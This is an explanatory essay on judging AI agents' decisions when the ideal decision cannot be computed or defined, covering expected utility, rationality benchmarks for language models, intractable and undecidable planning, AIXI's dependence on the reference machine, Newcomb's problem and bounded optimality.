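# How to judge the decisions of AI agents when the ideal decision is unknown, uncomputable or undefined

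## Scoring a decision against a correct answer

Evaluating an AI system's decisions means comparing what the system did with some standard of what it should have done. For arithmetic, or a chess puzzle with one winning move, the standard is the correct answer. People now also use language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can operate other software, to plan projects, manage budgets and choose which experiment to run next. For many of these tasks, nobody can state the ideal decision. It may take too long to compute, no program may be able to compute it, or people may disagree about what would make it ideal. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several substitutes for the missing answer, which sometimes lead to different conclusions about which of two systems decides better. All of these substitutes draw on the older practice of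 marking a decision against an answer key.

### Agents, gambles and expected utility

An *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. In current AI work, it is usually a language model with a task, some tools and a budget. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does after each possible history of observations. Its *environment* is the situation in which it acts, or a set of situations and how often each occurs. A language model's policy is encoded in billions of learned numbers that nobody can simply read, so evaluators mostly judge the policy by the choices it produces.

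*Utility* is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person or organisation the agent acts for. The *expected utility* of an action is the utility of each possible outcome, multiplied by that outcome's probability and added up:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

where a is the action, o runs over the outcomes, p is probability and u is utility. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, illustrate their tests of language models with a small gamble: take $5 for certain, or accept a 10% chance of $100. If utility is simply dollars, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, against 5 for the sure payment, and the agent should gamble. Now suppose the owner of the money cares less about each extra dollar, so that utility is the square root of the amount. The sure $5 has a utility of about 2.24, the gamble has 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the agent should take the $5. Both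 answers are correct for their own utility function.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard argument for maximising expected utility in the 1940s. It rests on four conditions on an agent's preferences among gambles:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- *Transitivity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some chance mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
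- *Independence*: mixing the same third gamble into both options does not reverse a preference.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. The theorem doesn't specify the utility function or the probabilities, so anyone who writes an answer key has to supply both.

A good decision can still turn out badly. In the dollar version of the gamble, the correct choice is to gamble, but an agent that does so wins nothing nine times in ten, while the cautious agent always gets $5. An evaluator who ranks the agents by their winnings after one round will therefore usually get the ranking backwards. More rounds help, but the agent that gambles still has only about a 61% chance of being strictly ahead after 20 rounds, and about 94% after 100. Psychologists call the mistake of judging a decision by its result *outcome bias*, and *Rationality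 Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for it. An evaluator who knows the odds can avoid this mistake by scoring the choice instead of the payout.

When the true probabilities are unknown, an evaluator can use the agent's own estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) takes each model's stated chance of succeeding at a job and checks whether the contracts it chooses maximise expected utility, for some utility function that increases with profit. This tests whether the model acts on its beliefs, not whether they are accurate, so a wildly optimistic model could pass and still go bankrupt.

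### What a yardstick has to fix

There is no agreed definition of a rational agent in AI, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found when they surveyed the field. Among the readings they list are deciding as a human would, reaching the optimal outcome, and reaching a good outcome as quickly as possible. These look like rival theories, but much of the disagreement comes down to three settings that any *yardstick*, meaning any rule for scoring decisions, has to fix:

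- the *reference point*, the performance with which the evaluator compares the agent: a perfect answer, a person, another program;
- the *situations* over which the evaluator takes the score, and whether the average or the worst case counts;
- the *costs* that count, such as money, time or computation.

The verdict on an agent can change with how its scores are combined, whether the cost of computation is counted, or what standard it is compared with. Suppose agent A answers 95% of finance questions and 55% of medical questions correctly, while agent B answers 72% of each correctly. With equal numbers of both types of question, A has the better average, 75% to 72%, but B has the better worst case, 72% to 55%. If a correct answer is worth $1, and A spends 10 cents of computation per question while B spends 2 cents, B also has the better average, with a net value of 70 cents per question to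 A's 65. Both agents' average accuracy is higher than that of a human who scores 70%, but more than 20 points below perfect.

### Benchmarks with an answer key

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) aims to define correct answers for economic decision-making in general. It divides economic rationality into 64 elements, each a capability for which some right answer exists, grouped into four settings: mathematical and logical foundations, decisions by one agent, decisions among several agents, and decisions on behalf of others. The elements range from addition to ignoring sunk costs to finding equilibria in games. Where theory gives no single recommendation, a question can specify the behaviour required, such as choosing a move from a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone).

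Raman and colleagues wrote templates for 49 of the elements, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo used them to generate 24,500 multiple-choice questions at different levels of difficulty. Two validators checked a tenth of the questions by hand and accepted 98.54% of them. Of the 14 models tested, GPT-4 Turbo did best. It answered 63.61% of questions correctly, which is about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Its results were excellent up to grade 5 of the benchmark's scale but no better than guessing from grade 9, where many questions require reading a table of payoffs for two players. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model) could not reliably beat guessing. These scores are out of date, since the models date from 2023 or earlier, but *STEER-ME* (2025) extended the method to 58 elements of microeconomic reasoning and 27 models. It also added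 a way to generate new questions so that developers cannot train a model on the test.

Raman and colleagues also recorded each model's lowest score across subject areas, which was often poor even for models with a high average. GPT-4 Turbo was least reliable at picking the option with the highest expected utility when the options were medical treatments. The score did not account for computation, although the experiment used $4,800 of calls to OpenAI's models and 13,240 hours of processor time.

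Where the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions allow more than one answer, Raman and colleagues assume in the STEER answer key that utility is linear in money. They say they chose this assumption for simplicity and do not think it is right in every circumstance. An agent with the square-root utility above would take the $5 and be marked wrong, even though it satisfies all four conditions.

*Rationality Check!* instead compares models' scores with published human ones. Zhou and colleagues collected questionnaires, reasoning puzzles and games from six research areas (psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and collective behaviour). Newer models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5 were less prone than people to most of the decision-making biases. But in game theory only one model, Google's text-bison, beat the human score, by 0.78 to 0.72, and GPT-4 fell below it.

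Part of the psychology score comes from asking a model how far it agrees with statements such as "I frequently take time to reflect on my thoughts", which measures how the model describes itself rather than how it decides. Many of the questionnaires have been public for years, so a model may recall the approved answer from its training text, a risk that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. In the games, copies of the same model play one another. The benchmark counts betrayal as the rational move in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma because it is the equilibrium, so two copies that both cooperate get a lower mark than two that both betray, even though the cooperating copies earn more.

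Risk is the clearest case of an answer key that depends on a disputable choice. Zhou and colleagues count both a lower appetite for risk and lower loss aversion as more rational. One of their items for loss aversion offers a choice between nothing and an even chance of winning $80 or losing $50, which is worth $15 on average. Turning down the gamble looks less rational on their scale for loss aversion but more rational on their scale for risk. STEER assumes linear utility, so it counts turning the gamble down as an error.

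### Newer models, and preferences nobody specified

Tests from 2026 suggest that elementary mistakes are disappearing faster than disagreement about what counts as a mistake. Tak and colleagues checked directly whether models met the four conditions, for instance by asking the same question with the options in reverse order. Models that reasoned in text before answering met the conditions more often than models that answered at once. When given no instructions about risk, the reasoning models also tended to maximise expected money, which is the correct answer under the STEER key.

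Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave investment choices to twelve models, including Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and restricted each answer to a single symbol. Every model scored a perfect 1.000 on preferring an option with both a higher return and a lower risk. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for several others. The models did worst on the test of irrelevant alternatives, with scores from 0.122 to 0.920, because adding a third, plainly worse option shifted the strength of their preference between the first two. All twelve models were risk-averse, and the strength of the aversion varied almost fourfold.

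So a model may lean towards caution when it answers at once and towards expected value when it deliberates, though the two studies used different models and questions and are only loosely comparable. Neither attitude can be called a mistake until someone specifies how much risk the owner of the money wants to bear. Buchanan and Foster argue more generally that when ends conflict, the choice depends on preference and can't be settled by analysis. A model's own preferences may be too inconsistent to stand in for the owner's. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), a single ranking of moral principles could account for the choices in 36 of 60 sets of dilemmas, and none of the five models chose consistently in all twelve of its sets.

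### Measuring the gap from a rational counterpart

Two proposals from 2026 replace the list of right answers with one quantity, the utility an agent loses by not being perfectly rational. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define it for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from numerical rewards. Let Q\*(s, a) be the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts perfectly from then on. The perfectly rational action a° is the one with the highest Q\*, and the *rational value loss* of any other action is

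L(a, s) = Q\*(s, a°) − Q\*(s, a).

If the best move is worth 10 and the agent's move is worth 7, the loss is 3. The expected losses over an episode add up to the *expected rational value risk*, which equals the total reward the agent misses by not following the best policy. Qian and colleagues also compute this sum over the states the agent met in training, and call the difference between the two sums the *rational risk gap*. The gap measures how much good performance in training can mislead us about performance in use.

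They measured the gap with a standard learning algorithm on two toy problems, driving a taxi around a grid and walking along a cliff edge. The gap widened as the training environment replaced the agent's moves with random ones more often, which made training less like the conditions of use. A mild penalty on large parameters cut the gap from 35.34 to 15.07 in the taxi problem and from 206.67 to 150.13 in the cliff problem, though the 35.34 figure has a spread of ±22.91 over five runs.

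All of this requires Q\*, which nobody has in a realistic problem. Qian and colleagues therefore substitute a learned estimate. If the estimate is wrong by at most ε, their guarantee loosens by 2Hε, where H is the number of steps in an episode. Rewards in their setting never exceed 1 per step, so an error of 0.5 loosens the guarantee by H, the maximum total reward for an episode. If the estimate is the agent's own, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, its measured loss is zero however bad the estimate is.

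*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Qian and He want to distinguish having the wrong values from failing to act on the right ones. They define *rational value risk* as the expected utility of a rational counterpart's answers minus the expected utility of the model's own. They use stand-ins for the counterpart because it is not directly accessible.

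For mathematics and programming, the stand-in is a perfect score. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the counterpart is assumed always to earn 1. The risk therefore equals the error rate. A value of 0.431 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics means that 43.1% of its sampled answers were wrong in that set-up. This stand-in does not match the definition, in which the counterpart is the best possible setting of the model's parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters may have no setting that solves every competition problem, so the 0.913 that Qwen2.5-7B receives on the same problems does not separate poor use of its capacity from a lack of capacity.

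For conversation, a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stands in for the rational counterpart. A judge model compares each answer with one that people preferred and awards 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. On a set of chat prompts called AlpacaEval, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored from 0.763 to 0.970, depending on which of four models was the judge. When Qwen2.5-72B was the judge, it gave itself 0.972 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.970, a risk of −0.002. That difference is well within the margin of error of ±0.014, but the design allows a stronger model to beat its own rational counterpart. The risk therefore measures a model's distance from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is strong but not ideal.

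### Forty hours and five projects

An agent dividing a 40-hour week among five research projects can do so in 135,751 ways, counting only whole hours. A laptop can list them all in a moment, but an evaluator can't rank them without knowing the value of each. That value depends on the chance that ten more hours will rescue a failing experiment, which can't be looked up in a table of past frequencies. It also depends on how much a modest, certain result is worth compared with a small chance of an important one, as in the $5 gamble, except that these outcomes have no dollar values. What the agent learns on Tuesday should change what it does on Wednesday, so the evaluator has to judge a policy rather than a fixed timetable, and there are vastly more possible policies. Nobody can rerun the week with the hours divided differently, so the evaluator may never find out whether a neglected project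 would have produced a breakthrough.

An evaluator could still test the agent for consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes checks that need no answer key, and suggests applying them to how an agent divides its time across tasks. The evaluator would vary the hours available and the time each task requires, then see whether any single utility function could explain all the choices. Andrews also stresses that a perfectly coherent agent may have terrible beliefs and goals. An agent that gave all forty hours to the least promising project every week, however much time each project required, would pass these checks.

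## Why an ideal standard may be missing

The evaluator of the forty-hour week has no ideal timetable to use as a standard, which can happen for several reasons. An ideal decision is *intractable* when a program could find it in principle but would need more time or memory than any real machine has. It is *uncomputable* when no program can find it, however long it runs. Sometimes an arbitrary choice determines which decision is ideal. Sometimes people disagree about what makes a decision ideal, or cannot list the options and outcomes it depends on. Faster computers help only with intractable problems, so an evaluator needs to know which of these reasons applies.

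### Problems that take too long

Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP.

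Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities is NP-hard in *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams of how uncertain events influence one another, with a table of probabilities for each event. For example, an alarm might ring after three coin tosses, A, B and C, if three rules all hold: at least one coin is heads, A and B are not both heads unless C is too, and B and C are not both heads unless A is too. Five of the eight possible results satisfy the rules, so the alarm rings with probability 0.625. With 300 coins there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible results. Deciding whether any result satisfies every rule in a set like this is a problem called 3-SAT, which is NP-hard. An agent that could always calculate the alarm's probability could also solve 3-SAT, because the probability is zero only if no result satisfies every rule.

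Approximate Bayesian inference is NP-hard too, according to *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, a page from CNRS, the French national research centre. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved this in 1993 for estimating the probability of an event, given some evidence, to within any fixed error below 0.5. An agent that answers "50%" to every question already has an error of at most 0.5, so unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee even a slightly smaller error in every case.

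Planning is harder still when the agent cannot see the full state of its environment. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that this kind of planning over a limited number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. A policy must specify an action for every history of observations after which the agent might have to act. With 20 steps and two possible observations per step, there are 1,048,575 such histories, and with two actions available each time, there are 2^1,048,575 policies. The best policy may be too long to write down, so nobody has a quick way to check it either.

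These results show that a fast method for one of these problems would give fast methods for a huge number of others, but they do not prove that no fast methods exist. Whether P equals NP was still unknown on 28 November 2026, when The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) appeared. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers have seen as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s, according to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

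NP-hardness describes a whole family of problems and is a poor guide to any one case. *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (Gigerenzer, 2019) gives the example of a politician who wants the shortest tour of 50 American cities. There are about 3 × 10⁶² routes, too many for any computer to check one by one. But in 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found the shortest tour of 49 American cities, and proved it was the shortest, by ruling out enormous groups of routes at once. An evaluator could therefore judge an agent's route for the politician against the exact answer.

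A theoretical speed-up can be equally misleading. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables must grow like 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. Even for 3-SAT it has no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that even the version that starts saving work soonest tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

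For many optimisation problems, theorists now know how good an efficient approximation can be. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). It implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard technique called semidefinite programming is NP-hard (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

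One of these problems is Max-Cut, which asks for a division of a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Semidefinite programming relaxes the problem by replacing each point's choice of group with a direction in space. The relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its value is at least the true maximum and at most about 1.14 times it. If the relaxed value is 1,000, the true maximum lies between about 878 and 1,000. An agent that gets 900 links between the groups has reached at least 90% of the maximum and may have reached all of it. If the unique games conjecture is true and P does not equal NP, no efficient method can guarantee a narrower range for every network. Even without knowing the maximum, the evaluator can tell that 900 links is better than another agent's 890.

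Checking preferences for consistency can also become intractable. Gigerenzer calculates that checking the completeness condition for every website would have taken 45 comparisons in 1992, when there were ten sites, and about 10¹⁸ in 2016, when there were about a billion. An agent that gives every option a numerical score meets the condition automatically, but an evaluator who sees only the agent's choices can test just a sample of pairs.

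### Problems that no program can solve

An agent controls a machine with two buttons and some hidden states. Each press changes the machine's state with known probabilities, and the agent sees nothing until it stops pressing. The question is whether any sequence of presses, of any length, leaves the machine in its target state with a probability above one half. A program can try all sequences of one press, then two, then three, and so on. It will eventually find a suitable sequence if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. No other program can answer the question for every such machine either.

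In work published from 1999 onwards, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon used this kind of problem to prove that planning under partial observation with no limit on the number of steps is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can always determine whether any policy beats a given threshold. In the button problem, no program can even reliably distinguish a machine with a sequence that is nearly certain to work from one on which every sequence nearly always fails.

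Discounting future rewards makes the problem less severe. Suppose each reward is at most 1 and counts for 90% as much with every step of delay. All the rewards after the 66th step then add up to less than 0.01, out of a possible total of 10. A program could search for the best 66-step policy, and a proved bound makes it almost certain that this policy would lose less than 0.01. Whether some policy is worth more than an exact threshold remains undecidable, but near-ideal planning becomes computable, though still intractable.

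The best-known uncomputable ideal is *AIXI*, an agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 as a theory of perfect decision-making in an unknown environment. AIXI starts with every environment that a program can simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It then chooses whatever maximises its expected discounted reward, updating the weights as it learns. Before any observations, it ranks policies by

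V(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where π is a policy, ν runs over the environments, V(π, ν) is the reward that the policy can expect in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, four times the weight of one with a 12-bit program. No program can calculate K in general, and the sum has infinitely many terms. A program can produce a series of improving estimates, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, but it never reaches the exact value.

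*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that computable policies can nevertheless come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Such a policy might, for example, look up AIXI's actions for the first thousand steps in a stored table and act arbitrarily afterwards. The table exists as a mathematical object, but the proof gives no way to fill it in, so it doesn't provide an evaluator with a nearly ideal program to compare an agent with.

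### AIXI depends on the choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the language, so an environment that takes ten bits to describe in one language may take ten thousand in another. Theorists fix the language by choosing a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice matters little for prediction, because changing the machine alters the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee, because its starting weights affect which actions it tries and therefore what it learns.

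Leike and Hutter's main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, one can choose a machine that gives a large weight to an environment which behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward after the first deviation. They call the state after a deviation "hell". With their threshold ε at 0.1, this environment has about 91% of the total weight, and the ordinary mixture of environments has the other 9%. If AIXI expects an average reward of 0.3 from pressing left, it expects at most 0.09 from pressing right, so it presses left even if pressing right would in fact bring the maximum reward forever. Nothing it observes while pressing left is evidence against hell, because the two possibilities look identical until it deviates. It will consider deviating only if the reward it expects from following the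 policy falls to 0.1 or below.

A second construction, the *indifference prior*, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime. The machine scrambles the agent's actions with every possible pattern, all equally weighted, so no action affects what the agent can expect and every policy is optimal.

These results also undermine a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy as V(π), the weighted average in the formula above. AIXI maximises this average, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out, so it gets the highest score when the test and the agent use the same machine. But Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on another machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which the policy scores arbitrarily close to the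 maximum.

Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For example, any policy that differs from always pressing left must press right at some point. Some environment leads both policies to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent presses left there and 0 forever if it presses right. The policy that presses right does worse in that environment, so it is not at least as good everywhere. The same argument works for any two different policies.

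Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine. Without one, it is hard to argue that these machines are contrived and that a natural machine would make AIXI behave sensibly. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but then somebody has to choose the reference machine. The dogmatic machine with ε = 0.1 also easily meets half of this requirement, since it needs at most four extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

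Another reply is to make the agent explore more. An agent called BayesExp approaches the best possible average performance in every computable environment, whichever reference machine its designer picks. To do so, it takes exploratory actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward. The standard it satisfies is also weak, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap where rewards are permanently low and then acting perfectly inside the trap. Leike and Hutter end by asking what a good optimality criterion would be. More recent work still needs a reference machine. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) measures a system's performance at different amounts of computation, and fixes one machine for comparing description lengths.

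Benchmarks involve a more familiar version of the same choice. In the previous section's example, agent A was better at finance questions and agent B at medical ones. Given their scores, A has the higher average if finance makes up more than 42.5% of the test, and B does if it makes up less. If the benchmark represents a particular job, its designers can use records of that job to set the proportion, but there are no such records for general ability.

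### Small worlds and unlisted options

Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics gave one of the standard theories of expected utility and described where it stops applying. As Gigerenzer reconstructs it, the theory needs a *small world*, where there is a complete list of future states, exactly one of which will occur, and of the consequences of each action in each state. A lottery is a small world. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to plan a whole life this way, and added that people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess by the same principle.

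The ideal standard is missing in the two examples for different reasons. Chess has exact rules and a best move in every position, but there are around 10¹²⁰ possible games, so computing that move is intractable. A picnic has no complete list of states. Suppose a planner lists "dry" with probability 0.7 and "rain" with 0.3, and values a dry picnic at 10, a wet one at 0 and a museum visit at 6 in any weather. The picnic has an expected value of 7, so the planner chooses it. Then the planner remembers that on one dry day in five the park closes for an event, which makes the trip worthless. The picnic's expected value falls to 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6, and the museum becomes the better choice. Each calculation is correct for its own list of states, but a longer list might change the choice again.

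A defender of expected utility can add one more state, "something I haven't thought of", and give it a probability. The planner then needs the value of a picnic in that state, and has little to base it on. Gigerenzer concludes that the axioms are not binding outside small worlds, and builds his own theory of simple rules from there. The example does not require so strong a conclusion, because the planner who remembered the closures made a better decision by doing the same kind of calculation with a more complete list of states. But it does show that an evaluator cannot treat any such list as the complete problem.

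The list of options can be incomplete, as can the list of states. The 135,751 ways to divide forty hours among five projects do not include merging two of the projects or dropping all five for a sixth. An answer key that ranks only these timetables cannot score an agent's proposal to merge two projects, even if the merger is better than every timetable.

### Goals that nobody can rank

An agent, or its owner, may also fail the completeness condition because two goals are hard to compare. Suppose a foundation's director must choose between funding research on a rare disease and a project to record a dying language, and has no preference. Someone then offers an extra $1,000 for the disease research. If the two projects had been exactly equal in value, the extra money would make the disease research the better choice, but the director may reasonably still have no preference. Philosophers call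 this the *small-improvement argument*, and many conclude from it that some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to one another. Others reply that one project is better but the director is unsure which, or that "better" is vague.

If the goals are truly incomparable, an evaluator might accept any choice that no other option clearly beats. This test works for single decisions but not always for sequences. An agent that holds the disease project with the extra $1,000 may swap it for the language project, then swap that for the disease project without the $1,000. Each swap passes the test because neither option is better than the other, but the agent ends up with the project it started with and $1,000 less. The evaluator therefore has to judge the whole sequence, and needs a rule for which earlier choices limit later ones.

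### Newcomb's problem

Experts can disagree about the right decision even when the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

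Under *evidential decision theory*, the agent calculates the expected value of each choice using the probabilities conditional on making that choice. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The agent should therefore take one box, as it should with any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Under *causal decision theory*, the agent counts only what its choice can cause. The contents of the boxes are already fixed. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so the agent should take both.

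Defenders of the evidential answer point out that agents who take one box end up richer. Defenders of the causal answer reply that this comparison is unfair, because the predictor offered those agents a fuller box. Among agents facing the same contents, those who take both boxes always have $1,000 more. An evaluator therefore takes the evidential side by ranking agents by average winnings, or the causal side by comparing agents with the same box contents. More computing power or more data about the predictor would not settle which comparison is right. The problem is somewhat realistic for software, since a developer can run a copy of a language model on the same question before deciding what to offer the original.

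### Is an agent closer to the ideal a better agent?

An evaluator might accept all these difficulties and still want to use the ideal as a distant target. The argument would have three premises:

1. There is an ideal decision.
2. An evaluator can estimate how far an agent's decision is from it.
3. A decision closer to the ideal is better than one further away.

If all three premises hold, measuring the distance is a sensible way to judge agents. The first holds for chess and Max-Cut, but it fails for Newcomb's problem until someone picks a decision theory, and for AIXI until someone picks a universal Turing machine. The second fails for most chess positions, whose true value nobody can calculate. It partly holds for Max-Cut, where a relaxed version of the problem limits how far away the ideal can be. Without such a limit, evaluators need a substitute for the ideal, such as the larger model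 that Qian and He used.

Economists have had a counterargument to the third premise since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their theory of the *second best*. An optimum usually requires several conditions to hold at once. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one of them cannot be met, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy, and meeting more of them may be worse than meeting fewer.

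In trade, for example, removing one tariff can cost a country money. Suppose a country can buy a product abroad for $8 from one supplier or $10 from another, or make it at home for $12, and it charges a $3 tariff on all imports. Buyers choose the $8 supplier and pay $11 with the tariff. If the government then removes the tariff for the $10 supplier only, buyers switch to that supplier and save $1 per purchase, but the government loses $3 in tariff revenue. The country is closer to free trade, but each purchase costs it $2 more overall.

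The same thing can happen inside an agent. An agent that chooses between sure payments and gambles to maximise expected money might have two faults. It estimates every chance of winning at twice its true value, and it accepts a gamble only if the gamble seems worth at least twice the sure payment. The faults cancel, so every choice is correct. Offered $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $30, which is worth $3, the agent values the gamble at $6, requires $10, and takes the $5. If a developer then corrects only the excessive caution, the agent compares $6 with $5, accepts the gamble, and receives $2 less on average than the sure payment, so removing one fault has made its decisions worse.

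The philosopher Julia Staffel addresses this problem in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), a book about what thinkers who cannot be perfectly rational gain by becoming more rational. Staffel accepts that satisfying more of the requirements of rationality need not help. But Staffel argues, partly through joint work with Glauber De Bona, that getting closer to the ideal does help when distance from it is measured in some ways, at least for *coherence*, the requirement that an agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

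Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it will not. If it pays 60 cents for a $1 bet on each, it spends $1.20, wins $1 and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. The nearest coherent beliefs, by straight-line distance, are 50% and 50%. Halfway there, at 55% and 55%, the sure loss falls to 10 cents, and at 50% it disappears. Accuracy also improves, since a common measure of inaccuracy, the sum of the squared gaps between each belief and the truth, falls from 0.52 to 0.505 to 0.50 whether or not it rains.

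Making beliefs coherent can make them less accurate if they move in the wrong direction. Beliefs of 90% for rain and 10% against are coherent, but if the day stays dry their score is 1.62, about three times as bad as that of the incoherent beliefs the agent started with. De Bona and Staffel's guarantee covers movement straight towards the nearest coherent beliefs, with suitably matched measures of distance and accuracy. It does not imply that a more coherent agent has more accurate beliefs than a different, less coherent one. Gigerenzer cites a 2016 study in which Nathan Berg and colleagues asked 133 economists about screening for prostate cancer and found a zero or slightly negative correlation between coherence and accuracy. The study compared different people, so it is consistent with the guarantee, but it is a reason not to rank agents by coherence alone.

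So whether the third premise holds depends on what distance means. If it means lost utility, as in Qian and colleagues' rational value loss, then closer is better by definition, but calculating the loss requires the value of the ideal decision. If it means how much an agent's behaviour differs from ideal behaviour, an evaluator may be able to measure it, but closer isn't always better. For example, someone who tries to jump a three-metre ditch and falls in after 2.9 metres has come closer to the ideal jump than someone who stays on the bank, but has a worse result.

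Imitating an ideal method can fail in the same way. The most direct way to find the shortest tour of 50 cities is to measure every route and keep the best. A computer measuring a billion routes a second would cover about one in 10⁴⁶ of them in a year. A program that always picks the nearest unvisited city next looks up at most 1,225 distances, and on randomly placed cities its tour is typically about a quarter longer than the shortest. This program doesn't follow the ideal method at all, but it is far more useful to someone who needs a route today. This is one reason to use *bounded optimality*, which compares an agent with the best program its machine can run.

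## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

To give the nearest-city program credit for finishing in time, an evaluator needs a reference point that depends on the computer as well as the task. The AI researcher Eric Horvitz was using the term *bounded optimality* for this idea by 1987, and Russell and Subramanian (1995) defined it precisely in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Roughly, an agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that its machine can run would do better, on average, in the situations its designer expects.

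### Four kinds of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare four properties a designer might want in an agent. One of their examples is a personal computer that plays chess against human grandmasters under tournament rules, with a clock.

- *Perfect rationality*: at every moment, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. In chess, it would find its best move instantly.
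- *Calculative rationality*: the agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end has this property, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.
- *Metalevel rationality*: for each decision, the agent chooses the best combination of thinking and acting. In chess, it would examine exactly those lines of play that lead it to the best move it can find within the time limit.
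- *Bounded optimality*: the agent runs the program with the highest expected score among all the programs that the computer can run.

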